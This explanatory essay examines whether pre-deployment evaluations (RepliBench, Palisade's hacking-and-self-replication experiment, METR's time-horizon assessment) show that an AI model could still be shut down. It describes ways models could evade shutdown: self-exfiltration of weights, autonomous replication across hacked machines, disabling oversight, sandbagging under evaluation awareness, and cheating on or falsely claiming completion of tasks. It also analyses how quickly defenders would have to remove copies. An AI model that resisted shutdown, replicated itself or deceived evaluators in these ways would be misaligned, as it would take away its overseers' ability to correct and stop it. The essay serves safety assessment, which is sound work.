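# Pre-deployment evaluations as evidence that an AI model could still be shut down

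## What defeating shutdown would take, and what a test can show about it

Before an AI company releases a new model, its staff and sometimes outside testers run pre-deployment evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Some of these tests bear on the basic safety claim that people could still stop the model if it misbehaved. Developers make this claim when the model has had few or no users, and they base much of it on how the model performed in artificial settings.

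For most software, the claim that it can be shut down would need little defense. A language model consists of its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and a developer stops it by ending the programs that run those weights. This is harder with an agent, which is a model that software has connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can carry out a task without a person directing each step. An agent can use these tools to alter the computers it works on. Testers and careful operators often confine agents to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment meant to keep their actions from reaching outside systems.

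### The four steps

Defeating shutdown means continuing to run, or keeping copies that can run, despite people's attempts to stop the system. People might still recover from that, for instance by tracking the copies down. Irrecoverable loss of control is the state in which they can no longer correct or shut down the system by any available means. A model that works against its operators gets there only if four things all happen:

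1. The model acts against being stopped.
2. It reaches a position that the stop command does not cover.
3. People fail to notice, or fail to decide, in time.
4. Their remaining means of stopping it fail as well.

To show that people could stop the model, it is enough to show convincingly that the model would fail at one step in this chain. Partly convincing evidence against several steps is weaker than it looks, because the steps are related. A model skilled enough to get a copy of itself onto a stranger's server is probably also better than most at keeping the copy hidden. Suppose, for illustration, that the model had a one-in-ten chance of succeeding at each of the four steps. If the steps were independent, its chance of completing all four would be one in 10,000. If the first step had a one-in-ten chance and each later step then followed half the time, the chance would be one in 80.

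*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds a score on a similar idea. It multiplies separate measurements of misaligned motive, harmful capability and evasion of monitoring. Across 13 models, the score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models failed in simulated long-running scenarios. But each scenario combined one aspect from each of the same three factors, so the correlation mostly shows that testing the factors separately predicts the results of testing them together. Nobody can check either kind of test against a real loss of control because, as Huang and colleagues point out, people can fully observe one only after it has happened.

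### Degrees of lost control

Writers use "loss of control" for events of very different sizes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) defines it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) treats these two cases as separate planning problems. If regaining control is possible but extremely costly, governments need a plan for containing the system and cleaning up. If it is impossible, no such plan helps, and the useful work is making infrastructure harder for an AI system to take over before control is lost.

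The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes three degrees of loss of control. Deviation covers events that cause some harm but are easy to contain, such as a coding agent wiping a company's database after being told to change nothing. Bounded loss of control covers great damage that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great expense. Strict loss of control is permanent and as severe as possible, and the main example is human extinction. The team reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost. They classed eight of those 12 as bounded and four as strict.

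Stix and colleagues meant to place each scenario on two axes, severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), but they used the same economic estimate for both. Their graph therefore cannot show a scenario with little damage and high persistence, such as a working copy of a model sitting idle on a forgotten server. Persistence is the axis that matters for whether people could shut a model down, and a system could be impossible to remove long before it did much harm.

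### Routes past the off switch

The most discussed way for a model to defeat shutdown is to have a copy of itself elsewhere. In self-exfiltration, a model copies its own weights to a machine its developer does not control. Autonomous replication goes further, with the model obtaining resources, setting up copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. The test suite RepliBench splits this task into parts. A developer's stop command works only on the developer's machines, so it can't stop a copy elsewhere. Copies are also a problem after containment. Gruetzemacher warns that a contained system might have left dormant clones on scattered devices, or might restart itself once people relax the containment.

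A model could also stay on its developer's hardware and run unnoticed. The stop command would still work, but no one would know to send it there. It could instead disable either the stop mechanism or the monitoring that would prompt someone to use it. Bengio and colleagues report that models have disabled simulated oversight mechanisms in laboratory settings.

The remaining way shutdown can fail is that people don't use a working off switch. A model might persuade the person in charge to leave it running. Dependence on AI can have the same result without persuasion or any hostile act. Gruetzemacher counts it as accidental loss of control when people have relied on AI systems for so long that they have lost the skills to manage without them, or cannot collectively agree to turn them off. Bengio and colleagues call this passive loss of control, as distinct from the active kind, in which the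 system itself undermines control. The four-step chain describes the active kind, and dependence skips its first step. A test of one model before release can hardly detect dependence, because it develops over years as customers and governments come to rely on AI.

### Which test bears on which step

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when it tries. It mainly provides evidence about whether the model could get beyond the reach of the stop command, and to some extent about whether it could stay hidden there. Releasing a model to see if it spreads would be irresponsible, so testers use proxy tasks, which are safer exercises that stand in for the dangerous one. In an example from *Safety Cases*, by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), the feared strategy is that AI systems survive and replicate on the internet at a profit, and the proxy is whether they can use a browser to open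 an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The gap between the two suggests how much the choice of proxy matters. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends measuring gradual progress towards a capability where possible, instead of only recording a pass or fail.

A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody has told it to misbehave, including whether it would resist being stopped. A model's skill is a poor guide to these tendencies. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured traits such as risk aversion and found that they produced predictable differences in performance between models with similar capabilities.

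In a control evaluation, a red team (people whose job is to attack) plays a hostile model to see whether the safeguards would still prevent harm. The evaluators assume the model is hostile and test whether the surrounding system would keep it where people can shut it down, and whether anyone would notice an attempt to avoid shutdown.

Results from a sandbox can mix these questions up. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, writes the chance that an agent's action takes effect outside its approved limits, at any given attempt, as a product:

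escape = (chance that the agent tries) × (chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed)

If a test records no escapes, the agent may have behaved well or the sandbox may have blocked it. The difference matters a great deal on release, when the model moves to an environment with different permissions. Few published tests give readers enough information to tell which happened. Of the 102 agent-safety evaluations that Bouke audited, only 26 treated it as a separate outcome when an agent stopped safely, by giving up or calling in a human, and only 20 recorded both that outcome and actions outside the agent's limits.

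All three kinds of test provide much less evidence about the people responsible for a shutdown. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, any part of which can fail on its own. Warning signs can arrive late or distorted, the people responsible can freeze, and an intervention can come at the wrong time or hit the wrong place. According to RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, the industry has no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, add that a working off switch protects nobody unless identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use it. They regard the authority to stop a system as only a claim if nobody has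 ever used or tested it.

A shutdown that worked once is better evidence, but it doesn't generalize far. People halted the OpenAI agents that broke out of a test in the summer of 2026, but the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that this gave no assurance that more capable systems could be stopped.

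Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an AI system would need to operate at global scale: data centres, networks, robots, production and power. Whether people could cut these off, and how much harm they would suffer by doing so, are questions for engineers and emergency planners that a model's test scores do not settle.

### Safety cases

Developers need an argument to get from test results to a claim about safety. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Clymer and colleagues borrowed the idea from British industry and adapted it to catastrophic risk from AI. In their version, the developer argues that the chance of a catastrophe during a set period of use stays below some threshold, such as 0.1%. They explain the main types of argument by asking how one might show that a robber will not steal a diamond.

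Clymer and colleagues describe four types of argument that a model will not cause a particular harm. An inability argument is that the model lacks the skills the harm requires, whatever setting it ends up in. A control argument is that the model might manage the harm if it were free, but the safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could cause the harm but will not. The fourth type, deference, is for a future in which people rely on the word of a credible AI adviser. Capability evaluations provide evidence for inability, and control evaluations provide evidence for control. Propensity evaluations are the natural evidence for trustworthiness, but Clymer and colleagues think that justifying a trustworthiness argument for advanced systems will probably require fundamental research advances.

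Inability is the simplest of these to state, but it still depends on many premises. The testers must have thought of the strategies that matter. Failing the proxy tasks must mean that a model could not carry out those strategies. The model must fail the tasks even after extra training to make it succeed, and that training must reliably bring out hidden skill. The model must also stay incapable throughout its use, even if users find better ways of running it or it keeps learning. Finally, the testers must be about as good at inventing strategies as the model is.

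Clymer and colleagues rate capability evaluations as potentially strong evidence, but only until models become too capable. A model able to do half of the world's cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous skills too, so developers could no longer argue that it is unable to cause harm. They expected developers to rely first on inability, then on control, then on trustworthiness.

### Why a failed task proves less than a completed one

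When a model completes a task in a test, it can do that task under those conditions, so interpreting the result requires examining the conditions. Bengio and colleagues cite a laboratory study in which researchers presented a model with weights they said were its own, and the model, given the opportunity, copied them to a new server. The model could therefore copy files within its reach, but this does not establish whether it could get past a developer's security to its real weights.

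A model that fails a test may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn it out. Trying to draw it out is called elicitation, and it can involve better instructions, further training or better scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work and gives it tools. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. In one test of hacking skill, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of memory flaws. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, and it exploited 71% at the first attempt and all of them with repeated tries. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound.

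What testers can conclude when a model fails a test depends heavily on how well they elicit its abilities. Suppose they initially think there is a 50% chance that a model can replicate itself, and the model then fails their test. If their methods would bring out a real ability 90% of the time, the chance that the model has it drops to about 9%. If their methods work only half the time, it drops to about 33%.

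Clymer and colleagues think that failing a task can be strong evidence if there is a wide margin of safety, meaning that the model also fails at much easier versions of it. This seems right for weak models. Nobody worries that better scaffolding would let GPT-2, a model from 2019, take over a data centre. Sometimes no test is needed. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that anyone who knows how GPT-2 was built can conclude that it cannot process audio. But the margin shrinks as models improve, and the objection from Barnett and Thiergart is strongest near the threshold.

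The possibility that tests miss a model's abilities is also a bigger problem for defeating shutdown than for misuse. To rule out misuse, testers have to be better than human attackers at getting dangerous work out of the model. A model acting for itself may use abilities that no human knew how to draw out. It might also recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) and underperform on purpose (sandbagging). Further training on human demonstrations can counter some of this, but not for skills that no human can demonstrate.

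The other kinds of test are lopsided in the same way. A red team can show that the safeguards have a flaw by getting past them, but if it fails, it may just be less inventive than the model. Propensity evaluations can also miss rare behaviour. If a model never resists a stop command in 3,000 test runs, the usual 95% upper bound on the true rate is still about one in 1,000. For independent runs, Bouke gives the chance of at least one event among N as 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance in a single run. At a rate of one in 1,000, a company that starts 1,000 runs has a 63% chance that the model will resist at least once, assuming it behaves in use as it did in the test.

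## Two tests of self-replication: RepliBench and Palisade's hacking experiment

If a model has working copies elsewhere, its developer can't shut it down just by switching off the machines it controls. Testers have tried to measure how close models are to being able to copy themselves since 2023, when the evaluation group METR, then called ARC Evals, released *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. METR tested whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new obstacles, a combination it called autonomous replication and adaptation. It built four agents and gave them 12 relevant tasks, but they completed only the easiest ones. METR warned that its tests could not rule out the ability in future models.

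Testers have since measured the ability to self-replicate in two ways. The UK's AI Security Institute uses RepliBench to score each component skill separately. Palisade Research, a security research lab, had agents carry out a whole replication on machines it had made easy to break into.

### The parts of replication, tested separately

The AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, adapts fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. An engineer starts from a failure, such as an aircraft losing power, and works backwards to the events that would have to happen first. The institute started from a model replicating across the internet and worked backwards to four abilities the model would need. It then divided these into 20 families of tasks. Its announcement gives the total number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another.

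| Domain | Example task | How the strongest models did in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Copy model weights to another server despite security measures such as encryption | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Open an account with Amazon's cloud service, including simulated email and text-message checks | Did well at renting computers, but failed identity checks |
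| Replicating onto compute | Set up a working copy on other machines, which must then do the same | Struggled |
| Persistence | Build a system for directing agents across a network of machines | Struggled |

Persistence here means keeping access to the new machines and staying out of human control for long periods. "Compute" means computing power, usually machines with the specialised chips that run large models.

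The institute ran everything in a sandbox. Where it could, it replaced outside services such as payment processors and cloud providers with simulated versions. For tasks that involved persuading people to hand over money, it simulated the people too. This kept the tests safe but made them less realistic. A simulated sign-up page has only the defences its designers thought of, while a real company also has staff who look into odd accounts.

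The institute tested seven models and scored them by pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on nine when the institute counted only the hardest variants. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds on only 7% of them would score about 50%.

Generous scoring suits an argument that a model can't do something, because ten failures are better evidence of inability than one. But the scores don't show how reliable the models were. Reliability matters for defeating shutdown because each failed attempt by a model to steal its own weights gives its developer a chance to notice.

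The clearest failure was on "Know Your Customer" checks, which banks and other financial companies use to confirm their customers' identities. The task was to produce a selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. Every model failed, and many tried to draw the card from scratch with basic graphics software. The institute took this as a sign that models would have trouble using the financial system without human accomplices. It also expected later models to score substantially better, because image generation had advanced since it ran the tests.

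Some of the other failures may not reflect a lack of ability. The institute saw models claim to have finished a task without doing anything, or skip subtasks that seemed ethically dubious. Some noticed that they were in a simulation and then refused to continue. Others stopped early despite instructions not to. All of these behaviors can lower a model's score without revealing much about its skill, and someone who wanted to use the model for harm might be able to train the reluctance away.

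### Which failures count as evidence of inability

The institute claims that, under the model of replication it considered, a system that cannot perform all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own, but it does not claim that a system able to perform them all could replicate.

The significance of a failed task depends on how the model would replicate. A system that pays for its computers has to pass identity checks, but one that breaks into other people's computers needs neither a bank account nor a cloud account. Similarly, stealing weights is hard for a model whose developer keeps them secret, but many developers publish theirs, and an open-weight model can simply download its own. An open-weight model that spread by hacking could therefore replicate without the skills tested in two of RepliBench's four domains. Failing a task is good evidence against replication only if every plausible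 route requires the skill it tests.

For a closed model, whose weights only its developer holds, the weight-stealing tasks are probably the most informative part of the suite, because the model cannot set up a copy of itself without its weights, however well it does on the other tasks. The models' difficulty with realistic defences in 2025 therefore supported the claim that people could still shut them down. The strength of that support depends on whether the defences in the test resembled the developer's own.

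Scores have risen quickly. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* looks back over 11 of the 20 evaluations, chosen from all four domains. The best model of early 2023 succeeded at them less than 5% of the time, but by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. In the third quarter of 2025, the five highest-scoring models were still best at obtaining money and compute, and weaker at installing copies on the new machines and keeping access to them.

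The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* warned that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to. The institute added that its tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and that a real attempt would require several of these actions in sequence, undetected.

A developer can use a score near zero to argue that a model is safe because it is unable to replicate. A score of 60% doesn't show that the model could replicate, but the developer can no longer make that argument and needs some other reason to think that people could stop the model.

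### From stage scores to a whole chain

Because RepliBench scores the parts separately, anyone who wants the chance of a complete replication has to combine the scores. Suppose a model passes each of four stages 80% of the time. If the stages are independent, its chance of completing all four is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41

or 41%. But the stage scores alone don't tell us whether the stages are independent. Imagine 100 runs in which the model attempts every stage regardless of what happened earlier, and fails each stage 20 times. If the same 20 runs go wrong at every stage, perhaps because they began with a bad plan, the other 80 succeed throughout and the chain works 80% of the time. If no run goes wrong more than once, the failures fall on 80 different runs and only 20 succeed. The same four scores are consistent with anything from 20% to 80%.

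Failures probably tend to cluster because the stages require overlapping skills, which would put the true figure above 41%. But two other differences between a test and a real attempt could matter more.

One is whether the model gets to try again, which depends largely on whether anyone noticed the failed attempt. With two independent tries at each stage, it passes each stage 96% of the time and completes the chain about 85% of the time. That is outside the range I gave for single attempts because a second try makes each stage easier to pass.

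Testers also prepare a clean starting point when they test a stage separately, such as installing a copy. In a real attempt, the model has to start from whatever it left behind at the previous stage, including its mistakes. Its success rate at that stage may then be well below 80%, and the whole chain could succeed less than 20% of the time.

Some evidence suggests that linking the stages is itself difficult. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes tests at Anthropic of whether models could replicate across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. Models with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) or fewer could complete many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole sequence. The tests were simplified,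 and Anthropic had removed some of the security steps, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026).

Very uneven scores are easier to interpret. With one attempt at each stage, a chain can't succeed more often than its weakest stage. A model that passes the four stages 90%, 90%, 20% and 20% of the time will complete the whole chain in at most 20% of attempts, and in about 3% if the stages are independent. RepliBench's 2025 results roughly fit this pattern, with high scores on early stages and low scores on late ones. An average over all the tasks would have made those models look closer to replicating than they were.

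The loss-of-control score from Huang and colleagues has this problem with averages. It multiplies motive, capability and evasion, so a zero for any of them makes the whole score zero, but it uses averages within capability. The replication test has 35 items, covering skills such as finding the agent's own files, retrieving weights, copying files between machines and starting the copy. Huang and colleagues combine the success rates into one replication score but give no formula for doing so. They average that score with one for software engineering to get autonomy, and then average autonomy with hacking and with knowledge relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

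Replication therefore makes up one sixth of capability. If a model that scored 0.8 on everything turned out to be completely unable to replicate, its capability score would fall only from 0.8 to 0.67. This weighting may be reasonable in a general measure of danger, because a model that can't copy itself could still do harm in other ways. But as a measure of whether people could shut the model down, the score gives too little weight to one of the most relevant facts.

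The final product is not a probability either, so the models' scores of 0.06 to 0.17 do not mean they had a 6% to 17% chance of escaping control. Each factor averages results from quite different tests, and Huang and colleagues leave the interactions between the factors to later work. Multiplying stage scores gives a probability only if each score is the chance that a model passes that stage after passing all the earlier ones. Neither Huang and colleagues nor the AI Security Institute measured that.

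### Copying with nothing in the way

Testing a whole replication at once avoids the problem of combining scores. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai did this with a much easier version of the task in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024). They told each of two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, to replicate itself as a running instance on the local device, and left it to work out how. Qwen succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama in five of ten. With so few trials, Llama's result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

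Pan and colleagues had good reason to choose open-weight models, because only an agent that carries its own weights can keep running after its developer tries to shut it down. If an agent relies on a commercial model, the agent and its copies all send their requests to the company's servers, and they all stop when the company turns those servers off.

The team also reported that an agent had used replication to avoid being shut down, but the agent was following an order. A person had added code to catch the shutdown signal and tell the agent to replicate before it was killed. The description names the signal as SIGKILL, which a Linux program cannot intercept, so the code must have caught a different signal or run in a separate program. The scenario is evidence that the agent could copy itself, but it is weak evidence about whether a model would resist being stopped.

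Critics on the forum LessWrong thought the "red line" in the Fudan paper's title was an exaggeration. *Have Frontier AI Systems Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* argues that the Fudan agents did not meet METR's standard, which also requires a model to make money and use it to get more computing power. A commenter in a thread named after the paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, described the task as copying a working setup to another folder on the same computer. A model escaping for real might have to guess how the setup worked, get it running efficiently across many chips, and avoid setting off alarms. Another commenter pointed out that anyone could pack a language model inside an ordinary computer virus, and that the result would technically also be self-replicating AI.

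These criticisms seem right to me about the label. Copying is one part of autonomous replication, and the Fudan agents did not have to obtain resources or keep a copy running against any opposition. Still, the study was a useful check on elicitation. OpenAI and Google had reported that stronger models could not replicate. Pan and colleagues got weaker models to do a version of it with small changes to the scaffolding, mainly asking the model to plan three steps ahead and reflect on each result. The companies had set different tasks, so this doesn't show that their results were wrong, but it does make their models' failures less convincing as evidence of inability.

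A later and larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), tested 32 systems and found that 11 could replicate. This time the agent had to log in to a target device, transfer its code and weights, install whatever was missing, and start a copy that answered requests. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion. But the agents were allowed onto the target device, and much of the difficulty in the real world is getting onto a machine without its owner's permission.

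### Palisade's experiment

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a May 2026 paper from Palisade Research, describes a test that also required a break-in. An agent began on one computer and had to get into another through a flaw in a web application. It then had to find login details, transfer a model's weights along with the software and instructions that made up the agent, and start a working copy. Palisade tried four classes of security flaw and did not tell the agents which one a target had.

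Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33%. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3.6-27B also succeeded in 33%, running on a single data-centre chip, while the larger but older Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 6% to 19%. A successful copy could then attack another machine and copy itself there. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* describes one run in which a Qwen agent moved through computers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, leaving a copy in each country and taking about 50 minutes per successful hop.

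Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports that success rates rose within a year from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's best models and from 0% to 33% for OpenAI's. The models RepliBench tested in 2025 had struggled to get copies running on new machines. A year later, the best model in Palisade's test usually managed both this and the hacking.

Claude and GPT-5.4 did not copy themselves, however. They have no access to their own weights, so Palisade gave them Qwen's weights to install. The 81% measures how well Opus 4.6 can break into a weak machine and set up a model there. If Anthropic had switched off Claude mid-run, Claude would have stopped, but the Qwen copies it had already started would have kept running. The experiment does not add to RepliBench's evidence on whether a closed model could exfiltrate itself. The open-weight models did copy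 themselves, and no developer has a stop command that covers those copies.

The most common objection is that the targets were too easy. Palisade deliberately built flaws into them and told the agents which machines to attack. Outside the laboratory, an agent would have to find machines that were both badly defended and powerful enough to run it. Palisade agrees that hardened defences would stop most attempts immediately. Its public simulator extends the measured results to an unlimited supply of equally weak targets. In that simulation, Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, with the number doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this result as an upper limit.

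This objection shows that the 81% figure is not the chance of a successful escape. It does much less to restore an inability argument, because many computers are badly defended and a replicating agent can choose the weakest ones it finds. The experiment didn't measure how often an agent would come across a suitable machine, which depends on the state of the world's computers as well as on the agent. A developer that wants to rely on such machines being scarce needs evidence that they are, and a test of the model can't supply it.

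Security experts who spoke to Live Science also raised size as an objection. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the agent "a worm with a planner attached" (a worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer) and put the weights at about 119 gigabytes. Moving that much data around a company's network would probably attract attention if anyone was monitoring it. Jeff Watkins, of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said the most powerful models need too many resources to spread this way.

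This is a strong point about the largest models, but small models are improving. Qwen3.6-27B did better in Palisade's test than an older model more than four times its size. Zhou and Freeman found that a model with 9 billion parameters could get a language model running on eight of the nine types of hardware they tried. In October 2026, they estimated that if small models kept improving at the historical rate, they would match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate in simplified tests by the end of the year. A model spreading across household devices might need days to double its number of copies, but no one could switch it off from a central point.

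Palisade's agents also replicated because Palisade told them to. The evidence on whether models would do so unprompted is mixed. Pan and colleagues (2025) describe cases in which an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people meant to shut it down, and copied itself without being explicitly told to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents on tasks modelled on real industry work, and reports that significant risks of self-replication were common when the agents were under operational pressure. The AI Security Institute, however, wrote in its trends report that there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. Part of the disagreement may be over what counts as spontaneous, since an agent that finds a shutdown notice in its files while pursuing a goal that a shutdown would frustrate has been given considerable prompting, even if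 nobody mentioned copying.

### Copies that nobody tries to remove

Neither RepliBench nor Palisade's experiment had defenders trying to find and delete the copies. RepliBench has tasks on keeping control of machines, but no opponent tries to take them back. Palisade counted a copy as a success once it was working, and an agent could fail repeatedly without anyone tightening security in response.

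This is a large omission for the question of shutdown, because whether copies spread depends on how long each one lasts as well as how often it succeeds. The number of copies grows only if the average copy produces more than one successor before someone removes it. At a success rate of 33%, a copy needs slightly more than three attempts on average to produce one successor. If each attempt takes 50 minutes and a copy makes one attempt at a time, defenders could prevent growth by removing copies within about two and a half hours on average. At 81%, they would have to act before most copies had made a second attempt. Defenders would have more time if the targets were harder to hack, and less if copies hid well or attacked several machines at once.

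## METR's 2025 assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: inability inferred from task length

RepliBench and Palisade's experiment both had models attempt parts of replication. In November 2025, METR instead used the results of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, on software tasks to argue that the model could not replicate (*Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5.1-Codex-Max*, 2025).

METR was looking for two abilities that it regards as precursors to an AI takeover. One was speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold. The other, which METR calls rogue replication, combines autonomous replication with defeating shutdown. The argument about rogue replication went roughly like this:

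1. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of about 2 hours 42 minutes.
2. If past trends held, OpenAI's models would stay below 20 hours for the next six months.
3. Rogue replication would take a horizon of more than 20 hours.
4. So this model and its near successors were very unlikely to manage it.

The second premise is there because a company can run a model internally before releasing it, so a test of the model it is about to release may not cover the most capable one it has.

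### How METR measures a time horizon

A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be much shorter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure to express AI ability in human terms.

METR times skilled people on each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. If nobody finishes, a researcher estimates the length. An AI agent then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail. Finally, METR fits a curve linking human time to the agent's success rate. METR (2026) explained the curve in a March note on its modelling choices, and it can be written as

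p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon, because models fail more often at longer tasks. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was only about 30 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.82. The curve is therefore shallow, meaning that the model failed a fair number of short tasks but its chance of success fell slowly as tasks got longer.

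METR calculates an error range by redrawing the tasks and attempts at random many times and refitting the curve each time. The 95% range for this model was 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also checked how much the estimate changed under other choices in the analysis.

| Choice | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2h 42m (1h 15m to 5h 50m) |
| Leave out seven tasks that seemed broken | 3h 28m |
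| Count cheating as success | About 3h 50m |
| Do both | About 5h 15m (2h to 17h 24m) |
| Use OpenAI's own Codex scaffold, on a slightly different task set | Under 1h |

METR counted 14 runs as failures because the model had unambiguously cheated. That seems right, since fooling a scoring program doesn't get the work done. Even so, on the most generous reading, the top of the error range was more than 17 hours, not far below the 20 hours that METR expected no OpenAI model to reach for six months.

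The error range also treats the human times as exact. In its March note, METR found that about 80% of its researchers' estimates fell within a factor of four of the true length. Long tasks matter most for an argument about 20 hours, but according to a January 2026 update (METR, 2026), the suite used for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max contained only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had successfully timed people on six of those.

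### Where the 20 hours came from

The 20-hour figure was a forecast of what OpenAI's models might reach, and METR chose it before asking what rogue replication would need. METR estimated a range of plausible growth rates from OpenAI's earlier models and combined it with the uncertainty in the new model's horizon. It then assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting forecast for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. METR rounded this up generously to 20 hours because other reasonable extrapolations also came out below that.

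METR then judged that a model at that level would still fall short. It would fail at least half the time on tasks like rebuilding a Flash video game by playing it, or setting up a language model to keep running through hardware failures. Tasks it could complete 80% of the time would probably be about a quarter as long as those it could complete half the time. A replicating system would also have to avoid fraud investigators and police, which METR expected to require more complicated operations and much greater reliability.

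This reasoning is sensible, but METR never said what time horizon rogue replication would require. It gave a number, with an error range, only for the model's own horizon. The example closest to replication was keeping a language model running through hardware failures, a hypothetical task that METR had not built or timed anyone doing.

Palisade's experiment gives some idea of the horizon that rogue replication might require. The most successful model in that test was Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon METR put at about 12 hours. A model with a horizon well below 20 hours can therefore hack a weak computer and start a copy there. This doesn't refute METR's third premise, because nobody was defending the machines, but the premise has to depend on the harder parts of rogue replication, such as keeping copies running while people search for them.

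### Whether software tasks can stand in for evading shutdown

METR treated its benchmark as a rough upper bound on what agents could do in the real world. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. An earlier METR study also found that experienced programmers became little or no more productive when they used AI, even on short tasks.

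Later evidence from inside AI companies supports the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's actual horizon and 41 times longer than Google's.

However, a different set of tasks can also give a much longer horizon. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimated GPT-5's horizon at 14.5 hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's original suite. A single horizon is an average over skills, and a model could be far better at a skill that matters for escape than at software work in general. Hacking is the obvious candidate, because models improved sharply at it in 2026.

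Replication also involves many steps whose success can be checked immediately, such as logging in with a password or starting a new copy. Developers can train models most easily on checkable tasks, which is a reason to expect fast progress on these steps. Models have done worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations in 2026, its staff considered none of them useful. An escaped system would need judgment to decide when to lie low or whom to deceive. The case that models can't survive determined opposition may therefore hold for longer than the case that they can't copy themselves.

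METR also left sabotage within AI companies out of this assessment. A model that disabled its developer's stop mechanism from the inside would not need to replicate, so even a sound argument about rogue replication covers only some of the ways a model could avoid being shut down.

### Repeated tries and groups of agents

A time horizon is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, and models sometimes complete much longer tasks. If the fitted curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max holds for 20-hour tasks, the model would complete about 16% of them. With ten independent tries at one such task, it would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

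METR tried the model on two tasks that METR thought would take a person more than 20 hours. The model and an earlier version of it made ten attempts in total and failed every time. That is reassuring, but if the true success rate were 16%, ten failures in a row would still happen about 17% of the time.

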